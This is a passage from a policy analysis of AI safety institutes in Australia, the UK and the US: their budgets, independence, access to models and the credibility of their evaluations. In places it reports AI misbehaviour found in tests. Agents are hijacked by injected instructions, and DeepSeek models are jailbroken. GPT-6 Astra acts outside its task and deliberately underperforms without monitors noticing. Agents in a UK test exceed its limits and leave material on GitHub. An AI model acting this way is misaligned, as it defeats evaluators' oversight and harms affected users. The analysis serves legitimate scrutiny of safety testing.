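Australia can use a partner's test results, but it needs its own staff to check them, because even good testers make mistakes. The builders of Zero Energy misconfigured a router and gave the models an unintended way in, a mistake that the UK institute found and reported. An Australian official who lacks the skill to repeat a partner's test has to trust that the partner has found every other mistake.

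Checking one result is much cheaper than running a large laboratory. Using the same assumptions as before, five technical specialists would cost about A$1.35 million a year. Computing and outside help would add A$300,000, bringing the total to less than a fifth of the institute's annual budget. The specialists could repeat a few important tests each year, vary the conditions and tell ministers how far to rely on the results. This seems a better use of a small budget than trying to do everything the UK does on a smaller scale.

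Australia also can't rely on a partner's institute to study Australian priorities. The UK institute decides what to test according to British needs, and it has no particular reason to study how an AI agent would behave inside Australia's health payment system. It shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. Australia may now see more of that work, but the UK will still decide how much.

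Foreign governments can also interrupt access to the models themselves. The Australian Academy of Science's *To make AI work for Australia's interests* says that Australian researchers and companies lost access to the world's most advanced models in June 2026, when the United States restricted use of those models to US nationals. The academy recommends investing in Australian computing power, research and skilled workers.

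More computers would help Australia test open-weight models, which it could keep doing whatever the US government decided. But extra computing power would not restore access to a closed model on an American company's servers, because that requires an agreement with the company and the US government's permission, or at least its tolerance.

### Should Australia spend more?

The independent MP Kate Chaney wants the government to raise the Australian institute's budget to as much as A$100 million a year. In an article for Pearls and Irritations, she points out that this is tiny beside a federal budget of A$735 billion. It would be about 14 cents in every A$1,000.

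Part of her argument is economic. She cites estimates that AI could add up to A$115 billion a year to the Australian economy by 2030, and thinks companies that test and certify AI will gather in countries with respected institutions. She also expects better technical advice to prevent clumsy regulation, because officials who don't understand a technology may restrict it too much. This last point is persuasive and doesn't depend on Australia becoming a world leader in any field. The A$115 billion is less relevant, since most of that benefit would presumably come from businesses using AI, whatever the size of the institute.

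Chaney also says that the UK institute gets early access to new models because of its funding. Money must help, because a company gains little from sharing a model with people who can't test it properly. But the US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI within a year of its creation, and it now has less than an eighth of the UK institute's funding. The UK institute also began with unusually good connections, since it grew out of a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A$100 million a year might make Australia a more attractive partner, but it wouldn't guarantee it the same access.

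Weatherall reports that a larger budget for the Australian institute had strong support at the AI Safety Forum in Sydney in July 2026. Good Ancestors, an Australian policy organisation that had campaigned for the institute, surveyed 139 AI safety professionals in January 2026. According to Failure First, an AI safety research project, 77 per cent recommended at least $25 million a year, and over half suggested more than $50 million (presumably in Australian dollars).

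Failure First's summary doesn't give the wording of the questions or explain how Good Ancestors chose the respondents, so the percentages are hard to interpret. Respondents would tend to name a higher figure if asked what budget Australia needs for what Failure First calls "meaningful sovereign capability" than if asked for the least money needed to check other countries' tests. People who work in AI safety may also benefit from more spending on it, although they know better than most what the work costs. The survey is reasonable evidence that specialists think the present budget is too small, but weaker evidence for any particular figure.

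AI companies spend far more than any of the three institutes. Weatherall notes that OpenAI spent US$19 billion on research and development in 2025, which equals the Australian institute's four-year budget about every nine and a half hours. No government institute can match this spending, but none needs to, because testing a model costs much less than building one.

Ayres told the June hearing that the institute had received "substantial investment", according to Dudley-Nicholson. He said its capability would develop over time to meet the challenges Australia faced, and confirmed that it was still recruiting. His point about timing is reasonable, since a new branch can't hire 100 good specialists in its first year, and the UK institute had more than two years to build its present team.

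The published budget only partly supports his promise. Funding more than doubles after the first year but falls in 2029–30, when the institute should be at its most experienced. Its staff can become more skilled, its tools can improve, and partners may do more for it, but any large increase in staff would need money that the government had not announced by early December 2026.

Australia's institute would supply the proposed regulator with technical expertise, according to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman. That makes the institute's limited capacity a more urgent problem. The government hasn't said how many models would need an independent evaluation. If five companies each released three important models a year, there would be 15 to assess. The UK institute averaged about that many over its first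 two years, when it tested just over 30 models, but Australia's institute would have a small fraction of the staff.

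## Does reliance on AI companies limit an institute's independence?

Yes, because the company that owns a closed model decides whether outsiders may test it before release and on what terms, and none of the three institutes has the legal power to require access. Even if no minister could dismiss an institute's head and the institute had to publish everything it found, it could still have nothing to report about an important new model because the company didn't let it test the model.

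Reliance on AI companies can also distort which companies an institute examines in public. The US institute could publish tests of Chinese open-weight models without asking anyone, but it needs the developer's help to do the same for an American closed model before release.

### What can a company control?

A company first chooses which version of a model to supply. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released on 9 June 2026, share one underlying model but have different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A test of one would therefore give a misleading picture of the other. Within three weeks of the release, Anthropic had also given Fable 5 a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Results from safeguard tests in May therefore did not describe the version available to customers in July.

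The company also decides how long testers have. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a framework under which companies could volunteer their models up to 30 days before release. The limit was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In a few days, testers can run the tests they have already built, but with a few months they can also design new ones, repeat a surprising result and give the company time to fix a fault before launch.

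The company also chooses whether to switch the safeguards off, as they were for the Zero Energy test, and how much of the model's reasoning the testers can see. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the company can show testers the full record, a summary or nothing. A model that fails to break into a simulated network scores zero whatever the reason. The record might show that it tried every route it could find and got stuck, which would be reassuring, or that it identified the network as a test and stopped trying, which would not.

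Finally, a company can ask for a say in what the institute publishes. Letting it check a draft for errors is reasonable, but a veto over the conclusions would be much harder to justify. Even without a veto or any pressure from the company, an institute that hopes to test the company's next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one.

Sometimes the company announces the institute's findings itself. In its June post, Anthropic reported that researchers from the US institute had tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". By then, administration officials had reportedly told the institute to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Gizmodo, citing The Wall Street Journal, names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those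 officials. Senator Budd wrote to Cairncross about the reports on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Given these reports, a political instruction is the most likely reason for the institute's silence about particular models.

The public therefore learned the institute's opinion of Fable 5 from Anthropic, the company selling it. The opinion may well be right, but Anthropic didn't say in its post how many attacks the researchers tried or how long they had.

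### What access does an assessor need?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent answer. It calls for outside auditors to check AI companies' safety claims as financial auditors check accounts, using information that the public never sees. It reports that companies usually grant such access through individual contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that companies can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

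Their proposal goes well beyond testing a model. Depending on the audit's purpose, an auditor might need to examine the model's internal workings, how the company trained it, how the company divides its computing power, and records of its decisions. The auditor might also interview staff. From these sources, an auditor could learn things that a test like Zero Energy can't show, such as whether thieves could steal the model or whether the company is already using a more dangerous one internally. The access the institutes have publicly described is mostly to models.

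Brundage and colleagues rank audits by how much an outsider can rely on them:

- Level 1 is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI in general.
- Level 2 requires more confidential information and less trust in the company's own statements, and it covers risks across the whole company. They want the most advanced developers to reach it soon.
- Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. At level 4, the auditor could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to change the conclusions.

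A company would be able to correct factual errors through a set procedure, but not to influence the conclusions. The public could get a shortened report while the company's board, and sometimes a regulator, received the full one. Each finding would lapse once the assumptions behind it stopped being true, which would have dealt with the change to Fable 5's safeguards.

Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which assess AI models, so they may benefit from a larger market for audits. They also know from experience what companies tend to hold back. Brundage and colleagues had private auditors in mind, both commercial and non-profit, but a government institute needs the same information to reach the same conclusions.

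### What have the companies agreed to?

The US institute has the widest set of announced agreements. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that every major American frontier developer now takes part, and that all do so voluntarily.

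CAISI's access to models seems good. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers "frequently" supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. But the announcement leaves out who may end an agreement and who approves a report.

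The UK institute has no right to insist on testing a company's models before release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) lists the institute among the organisations that tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch in June. Less than three months later, Anthropic declined to give the institute Mythos 5.1 before release, although similar American organisations had it, according to a Financial Times report relayed in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic may have been responding to the White House's reported request that American authorities test new models first.

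There is better news on publication, as the institute's Frontier AI Trends Report included findings that were unflattering to every company it had tested.

Of the three countries, Australia has the fewest written terms with AI companies. The memorandum of understanding that the Australian Government (2026) signed with Anthropic on 1 April is a statement of intent with no legal effect. Its only commitment involving the institute is to "technical exchanges and collaborations". It does not cover testing unreleased models, ending the arrangement or publishing results.

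In its announcement, Anthropic described the deal more generously than the memorandum does. It promised to take part in joint safety evaluations. It also said the arrangement mirrored those it has with institutes in the US, the UK and Japan, and mentioned early access when describing those. The two sides may have agreed on these terms separately, as the memorandum allows. If they haven't, Australia has only the company's announcement to rely on for them.

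The Australian Government (2026) signed a similar memorandum with Microsoft on 23 April. Its research plans are more specific and include exchanges on how to evaluate high-risk capabilities and joint work on people who become emotionally dependent on chatbots. The memorandum also has no legal effect and no clause on access to models.

| | UK institute | US institute | Australian institute |
|---|---|---|---|
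| Is access voluntary? | Yes | Yes | Yes; the Anthropic and Microsoft memorandums don't mention access to models |
| Who may end it? | A company can decline to supply its next model | A company can decline to supply its next model; the announcement omits the formal terms | Either side, because the memorandums don't bind them |
| Who approves publication? | In practice, the institute publishes its own findings | Officials reportedly ordered it to stop publishing; the companies' rights are undisclosed | The memorandums don't cover this |

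Toby Walsh, a researcher at the University of New South Wales, told the Australian Associated Press that it "won't be good enough just to ensure that the Anthropic models are safe". He also named Google and OpenAI in the remarks, which Shepparton News carried. His concern was soon borne out when an agent belonging to OpenAI, which neither memorandum covers, got into an Australian health portal in June.

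Both memorandums also combine safety with business. The one with Anthropic covers energy, start-ups and the use of AI in the public service, and the one with Microsoft mentions a A$5 billion investment. Tim Ayres signed both as industry minister. Each memorandum provides a useful protection by ruling out preferential treatment in regulatory decisions, but a harsh report on either company would still go to the minister who had signed a partnership with it.

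Anthropic announced A$3 million in partnerships with Australian research institutions at the same time, nearly as much as the Australian institute's first-year budget of A$3.5 million. The projects concern disease diagnosis and computer science education as well as research, and there is nothing improper about them. But the institute relies on outside experts, so it should know which of them receive funding from the companies it tests.

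### Staff who move between companies and institutes

Somebody who has built safeguards at an AI company knows where they are likely to fail and which questions the company would prefer not to answer. That person may also have a conflict of interest, sometimes a financial one. Anthropic's latest funding round valued it at US$965 billion, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. A former employee who had kept 0.001% of its shares would have a stake worth about US$9.65 million, and a bad test result could reduce its value. Officials may also be loyal to old colleagues, or want to stay on good terms with a company because they hope to return to it or join it.

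General public service rules cover some conflicts of interest. In the US, a criminal law bars federal officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, and ethics rules generally bar them for a year from working on matters involving a recent employer. Australia's Public Service Act requires staff to disclose personal interests connected with their work. The UK's business appointment rules can delay or restrict the jobs that civil servants take after they leave.

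Under the American rules, Collin Burns could have recused himself from decisions about Anthropic. Instead, his appointment ended after four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

Recusing staff with conflicts of interest is harder in a small institute. If the only two biological weapons experts among Australia's 16 or so technical specialists had come from the same company, keeping them away from that company's models would leave nobody at the institute qualified to run the biological weapons tests. The institute could let them explain how the model works while someone from CSIRO or the UK institute judged the results.

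Brundage and colleagues recommend stricter rules for auditors, with mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and a cooling-off period for people moving in either direction between auditors and AI companies. Some specialists come to the UK institute for a few years on much lower pay and expect to return to industry, so a year's wait before joining a company might stop them from coming at all. Requiring them to disclose and sell their shares, and to stay out of work on a company once they start discussing a job there, would deter fewer of them and remove much of the conflict of interest.

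### The American restrictions of June 2026

An Australian institute could lose access to AI models even if it had excellent relations with every AI company, because most of the leading closed models belong to American companies and the US government can restrict foreign access to them. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

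The restrictions lasted 18 days. On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

The Australian Academy of Science's *To make AI work for Australia’s interests, we must invest* describes this as Australia losing access to the world's most advanced models, which is a little too broad. The order covered two models from one company, Anthropic's other models stayed available, and most Americans also lost access for the first two weeks. But OpenAI also limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the US government's request, as CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reported. The academy is right about the underlying weakness, since Australia had no say in either decision.

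Other allies also lost access. Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Australia therefore can't rely on another country's institute for access to a model, because the same order may cut off that institute too.

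It is unclear whether the US government had the legal power to do this. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by an international law firm, calls the order unprecedented. The Commerce Department treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had said for years in published opinions that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department that power, and an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the order.

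Lifting the controls didn't restore the old arrangement. Ghaffary and Eastland report that Anthropic agreed to work with the US government on "protocols and standards" for future models. It also promised designated US agencies expanded early access to its most capable models, staff to work beside the testers, and substantial computing power. The US institute may gain from this, but for the Australian institute it means the US government is likely to be involved earlier in decisions about who else can test a model.

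### Should access be voluntary?

The best argument for voluntary access is speed. The US institute had agreements within a year, while the UK's promised AI bill has still not appeared. An institute that waited for legal powers before starting would have missed several generations of models.

Companies may also be more candid when access is voluntary. A company that wants the test to succeed can send engineers to explain how the model behaves and where they think its weak points are, whereas one acting under a legal order may send lawyers and provide only what the order specifies. To draft a good order, the institute would need to know what to ask for, which is difficult when only the company knows what it has.

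If Anthropic provides the model, the computers and some of the people for the US institute's tests, the institute may find it hard to run a test that Anthropic dislikes. It can accept the help for routine work and keep enough staff and computing power to repeat the most important tests alone.

Voluntary access is also least reliable when it is most needed, because the company with the most alarming model has the strongest reason to delay or avoid sharing it. A careful company that does share its model may suffer bad publicity that its rivals avoid. A legal duty on all companies to provide access would remove this disadvantage and weaken any company's threat to withhold its next model.

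Anthropic itself wants legislation. In its June statement it accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It complained that the order against Fable 5 did not include specific details of the security concern. Anthropic was defending its own product and would benefit from rules that bound its rivals. Even so, its complaint is a good reason to attach conditions to any power over AI companies, such as written reasons and a right of appeal.

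An AI institute with legal powers could still do most of its work under agreements with companies and use the law when a company refused. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau, for example, can compel witnesses to answer its questions, but it can also simply ask them. Australia may soon try something similar with AI. *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) reports that the government plans to make independent evaluations mandatory through legislation expected in early 2027.

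Such a law would give Australia power over a company that wants to sell a model there. Australia would have much less power over a model that the company keeps for internal use or offers only to American customers, and none over the US government if it again banned the export of a model. Australians could still be harmed by a model that nobody in Australia is allowed to use, because someone abroad could use it to attack an Australian hospital or bank. For information about such a model, the Australian institute would have to rely on what the company, the US institute or the UK institute was willing to tell it.

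## Does independence make an institute's evaluations more credible?

Independence gives informed outsiders more reason to believe an institute's reassuring report, provided the institute's tests are good enough to find a danger. When an institute reports that it found nothing seriously wrong with a model, outsiders need to know whether its testers would have noticed a serious problem, which depends on technical capacity, and whether the public would then have heard about it, which depends on independence.

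### A worked example

Suppose 20% of new models are dangerous, and an institute's test flags 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. These percentages are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous. The test flags 160 of them and misses 40. It also flags 80 of the 800 safe models and clears the other 720. The institute therefore publishes 760 clean reports, 40 of them about dangerous models. A model with a clean report has a 5.3% chance of being dangerous, or about one in nineteen, compared with one in five before the test.

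Now suppose officials turn half of the 240 adverse findings into clean reports, 80 of them about dangerous models and 40 about safe ones. There are then 880 clean reports, of which 120 are about dangerous models, so the chance that a model with a clean report is dangerous rises to 13.6%.

An honest institute with a poor test does even worse. If the test catches only 30% of dangerous models, it misses 140 of them and still clears 720 safe ones. That makes 860 clean reports, and a model with a clean report has a 16.3% chance of being dangerous.

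| Institute | Clean reports | Dangerous models among them | Chance of danger after a clean report | Chance of danger after an adverse report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good test, honest reporting | 760 | 40 | 5.3% | 67% |
| Good test, half of adverse findings changed | 880 | 120 | 13.6% | 67% |
| Poor test, honest reporting | 860 | 140 | 16.3% | 43% |
| Poor test, half of adverse findings changed | 930 | 170 | 18.3% | 43% |

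With these numbers, officials would have to change about 69% of the adverse findings to do as much damage as the poor test does. Other assumptions would give a different figure, but legal protection can't make up for a test that misses most of the problems it is meant to detect.

The last column shows that pressure to hide bad news doesn't make the bad news an institute still reports any less believable. If an institute might be under pressure from a minister or a company, outsiders should still take its warnings seriously but be more doubtful when it reports that all is well.

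Outsiders usually don't know whether anyone has interfered. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that the institute is honest and a 50% chance that officials change half of its adverse findings. For them, the chance of danger after a clean report is 9.8%, even if the institute is honest. Its clean reports are therefore much less informative to outsiders if it can't show that it is honest. This is a good argument for formal independence, because few people can find out what an official said to the head of a branch, but anyone can check the protections written into an act of parliament.

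### Evidence from pollution auditors

The best experimental evidence on this question comes from Gujarat, India, where industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who checked their pollution. An auditor who reported high pollution risked losing a customer. In a two-year field experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed the audit market for one group of plants to give auditors a reason to report accurately, and compared the results with those under the usual system.

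Under the usual system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true emissions were typically higher. Incompetent auditors would have made mistakes in both directions, so the main problem seems to have been the auditors' incentives.

Duflo and colleagues found that after the incentives changed, auditors reported more truthfully and far fewer plants falsely appeared to meet the standard. The more truthful reporting also led the plants to reduce their pollution.

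The experiment is strong evidence that testers' reports can depend on who has power over the testers. It is weaker evidence about AI safety institutes because AI companies don't hire or pay the three institutes, although they control access to closed models. The experiment also changed auditors' incentives, not the legal form of a government body, so it can't show whether a statutory authority in Australia would report more honestly than a branch.

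Pollution is also easier to check than a model's capabilities. A second auditor can measure the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit. Two competent teams can get different scores from the same model, and no law limits how well a model may hack. The Gujarat plants also answered to a regulator, whereas an AI company can ignore an institute's findings without legal penalty. Better reporting might therefore have less effect on AI companies than it had on the plants.

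### American tests of Chinese models

The US institute's reports on Chinese models raise the opposite worry from the one in the worked example. The US government had a reason to want bad news about these models, so the risk was that the reports would exaggerate the danger. Suppose officials turned half of an institute's clean reports into adverse ones. With the good test, the chance that a model with an adverse report is dangerous would fall from 67% to 29%, not much above the 20% chance before testing.

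The institute, then called CAISI, published its first big evaluation on 30 September 2025, comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the testers used 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. Some were public, and the institute had built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

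The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks. One American model, GPT-5 mini according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), performed about as well as DeepSeek's best and cost 35% less.

The biggest differences were in security. The testers tried hijacking AI agents by giving them malicious instructions that conflicted with the user's task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than those built on frontier American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and stole passwords. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing a request to get around a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests,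 compared with 8% for the American models.

The institute also tested for political bias and found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. iHLS, a security news site, reports that the test had 190 questions about Chinese history and politics.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the results as "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) linked the evaluation to President Trump's AI Action Plan, which had called for such work two months earlier. A reader could fairly suspect that the government wanted this answer before testing began.

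Four more evaluations followed. They make it possible to check whether the institute only ever found what officials wanted.

| Chinese model and report date | Findings that suited the officials' message | Findings that didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Behind leading American models on hacking and software tasks; heavily censored in Chinese | Beat every American model in the comparison on one mathematics test |
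| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About eight months behind the American frontier | Cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Answered more sensitive biology questions than American models | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release; resisted every publicly known hijacking attack in the test |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Far behind the best American models at hacking | Completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts |

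The V4 result is the strongest evidence that the institute was not simply producing propaganda. In September 2025, higher cost was one of its main criticisms of DeepSeek. Seven months later, CAISI (2026) listed among its key findings that DeepSeek's new model was usually the cheaper one. An institute producing propaganda would probably have chosen a different comparison or left out cost.

The hijacking results also changed. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of the 31 public attacks worked. Against attacks that an automated system had tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as American closed models. CAISI thus published evidence that not all Chinese models share the weakness it had found in DeepSeek.

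### Doubts about the method

Eric Hartford, who develops AI models without the usual safeguards, called the 2025 evaluation a political hit piece. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he mixes complaints about the institute's motives with complaints about its method, and the two need separate answers.

Some of his complaints about method are wrong. He says the testers didn't compare DeepSeek with any other open models, but they included OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is open-weight. He also treats the cost finding as a claim about the price per token, the unit of text that companies charge for, but NIST compared the total cost of reaching a similar level of performance.

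Other complaints are fair. The institute tested for Chinese political bias but not for American bias, so its results can't show which country's models are more biased overall. Outsiders also can't repeat a test that the institute keeps private. Hartford accepts that DeepSeek's models were easier to jailbreak, which he attributes to less spending on safety training. Because he is such a hostile critic, his agreement lends the finding some support, though it isn't a replication.

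The most useful technical criticism concerns the claim that V4 was eight months behind. To arrive at this number, the institute used item response theory, a statistical method that examiners developed to compare students who may have answered different questions. The method gives every model an ability score and every task a difficulty score. The chance that a model solves a task depends on the gap between the two:

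probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(ability − difficulty)</sup>)

The institute then converts ability to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. The institute found that the older American model closest to V4 in ability was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier.

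Brand and Lambert (2026) point out in *Latest open artifacts (#21)* that V4's low score depends heavily on three of its nine benchmarks. One was a set of hacking puzzles, where V4 attempted only some of the tasks and the institute estimated its results on the rest. Another was PortBench, the institute's private test of translating software between programming languages. The third was a test of abstract reasoning, which the institute scored differently from the public leaderboard.

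V4 was between 33 and 39 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on these three benchmarks, but never more than about seven points behind on the other six. The institute gave equal weight to each of five subjects. V4 took only one hacking benchmark and one abstract reasoning benchmark, so each counted for about a fifth of the total weight. PortBench was one of two software benchmarks, so it counted for a tenth. Together, the three disputed benchmarks made up about half of the total weight.

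Evaluators have a good reason to rely on private tests, however. A developer can train a model on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, which inflates the model's score. V4 did better on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report than on PortBench, which DeepSeek could not have trained on. This might mean that V4's public scores were inflated, or that PortBench measures something V4 is bad at. An outsider can't tell which without seeing the test.

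Brand and Lambert also object that the institute used a simple, standard setup for coding tasks. Programmers normally run these models inside specialised software, where the models may do much better. The standard setup makes the comparison consistent but may understate what every model can do. Brand thinks the true gap between open and closed models is smaller than Lambert does.

Other estimates also show a gap, but mostly a smaller one. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reports that DeepSeek's own technical paper put V4 about three to six months behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Using the same index, Brand and Lambert put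 the gap between open and closed models at about three to seven months since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The institute's estimate of eight months is reasonable, but at the high end of the range.

Its estimate of GLM-5.2's hacking skills is better supported. The institute judged the model about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. The UK institute separately estimated a lag of four to seven months, which is consistent with this.

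The UK and US institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, so the result is not independent support in the same way. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed on average 17 of the 32 steps in the UK institute's test The Last Ones, while the best American models completed 28.5. In 41 tests of exploiting flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never took full control of its target, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. The British testers could have objected to an unfair comparison, which makes the result more credible than one from the US institute alone. But any mistake in the shared test would have affected both institutes.

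### Doubts about the motive

These results are hard to explain if officials were inventing or rewriting scores. But a government can influence an evaluation in less obvious ways, by choosing its subject and wording.

The CAISI evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, described the model as only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. The model's score was unchanged on one hacking test but rose from 36.7% to 50.5% on another, and it rose by about seven percentage points on both mathematics tests. "Modest" is a defensible summary, but the results are somewhat better than it suggests. Readers can judge the description for themselves because the US institute published the table of scores with it.

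The choice of which models to evaluate is harder to check. All five evaluations were about Chinese models, with American models included only for comparison. This was publicly known government policy, but a series of accurate reports about one country's products can still mislead people about how those products compare with others. Customers of American companies also need to know about faults in American models.

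The timing makes this more worrying. Officials had reportedly told the institute by June 2026 to stop publishing its evaluations, yet it published reports on the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July. Either the instruction allowed exceptions or the press accounts of it were incomplete. If the exceptions were for Chinese models, the institute could publish findings that helped American companies but not findings that might harm them. There isn't enough public evidence to say whether that happened.

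A statutory institute might have run the same tests on DeepSeek, since a government can legitimately ask for a study of foreign AI. But it could have published the results without a minister's statement declaring victory, and nobody could have stopped it from publishing reports on American models too. Leaving out the minister's statement would have done the government no harm and made the findings easier for a sceptical reader to accept.

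### British tests of American models

The UK institute's report on Claude Mythos Preview is a useful contrast because Anthropic had already said the model was too dangerous for general release. Sceptics thought this claim might be marketing, and an outside test could have contradicted either side.

The institute found that Claude Mythos Preview was a clear advance on earlier models. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), it solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which are hacking puzzles where the goal is to find a hidden piece of text. No model could complete any task at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step test, which it completed in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

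But the institute didn't endorse everything Anthropic had implied. It could not determine whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems, the journalist Tom Quinn reported for the technology site Digit. A month later, the institute tested a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that this version also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated network that no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. The institute still described evaluations as "an imperfect measure of AI's real-world impact".

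Many outsiders seem to have found this believable. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026), for instance, the software developer Simon Willison called the April report an independent analysis that backed up Anthropic's claims. He didn't discuss the institute's place inside a government department. He is only one reader, but his reaction suggests that a technical audience may judge an institute more by its work and its distance from the company than by its legal form.

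Figures in the US institute's GLM-5.2 report offer a partial check on the UK institute's view that Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. Mythos Preview scored 57% at exploiting browser flaws, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5, which supports that view. On capture-the-flag puzzles, GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead, at 71% to 66%. This gives some support to the sceptics described in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, who argued that GPT-5.5 was just as good on a range of tests.

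High hacking scores were not really bad news for Anthropic, because they confirmed its warnings. The institute's findings on GPT-6 Astra were more awkward for OpenAI, because they could worry customers about a product it had just released. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a summary by the analyst firm Futurum Group, the institute found that in a minority of cases the model took actions outside its assigned task, including simulated attacks on the software supply chain, even when the testers had made the limits explicit.

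OpenAI had already disclosed problems with Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) classified Astra as the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". These disclosures made the institute's findings easier to publish than if OpenAI had promised that the model was harmless.

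Astra also shows a limit of independence. Futurum Group reports that, in adversarial tests, the model could deliberately underperform without detection by monitoring systems designed to catch this. If a model underperformed undetected in an institute's test, even an honest institute with a protected head would publish a clean report. In the worked example, such underperformance would lower the share of dangerous models that the test catches, and only better testing would raise it.

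The UK institute has also published bad news about itself, disclosing in August 2026 that AI agents had acted outside the limits of one of its hacking tests. SecurityBrief UK reports that the institute worked with GitHub, a website where programmers share code, to remove what an agent had left there and tell the affected users. The institute then tightened internet access during tests and began monitoring agents in real time. OpenAI said two of the 19 events involved its GPT-5.6 Sol model and the rest another company's models.

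This disclosure is good but not conclusive evidence of candour. GitHub and the affected users already knew that something had happened, so the institute could not have relied on keeping it quiet. Still, it explained what it had changed when it could have issued a vague apology.

### Bad news for the institute's own government

The UK institute has therefore published findings that were unwelcome to AI companies while it was part of a government department. Its Frontier AI Trends Report is another example. These cases show that a departmental institute can criticise companies.

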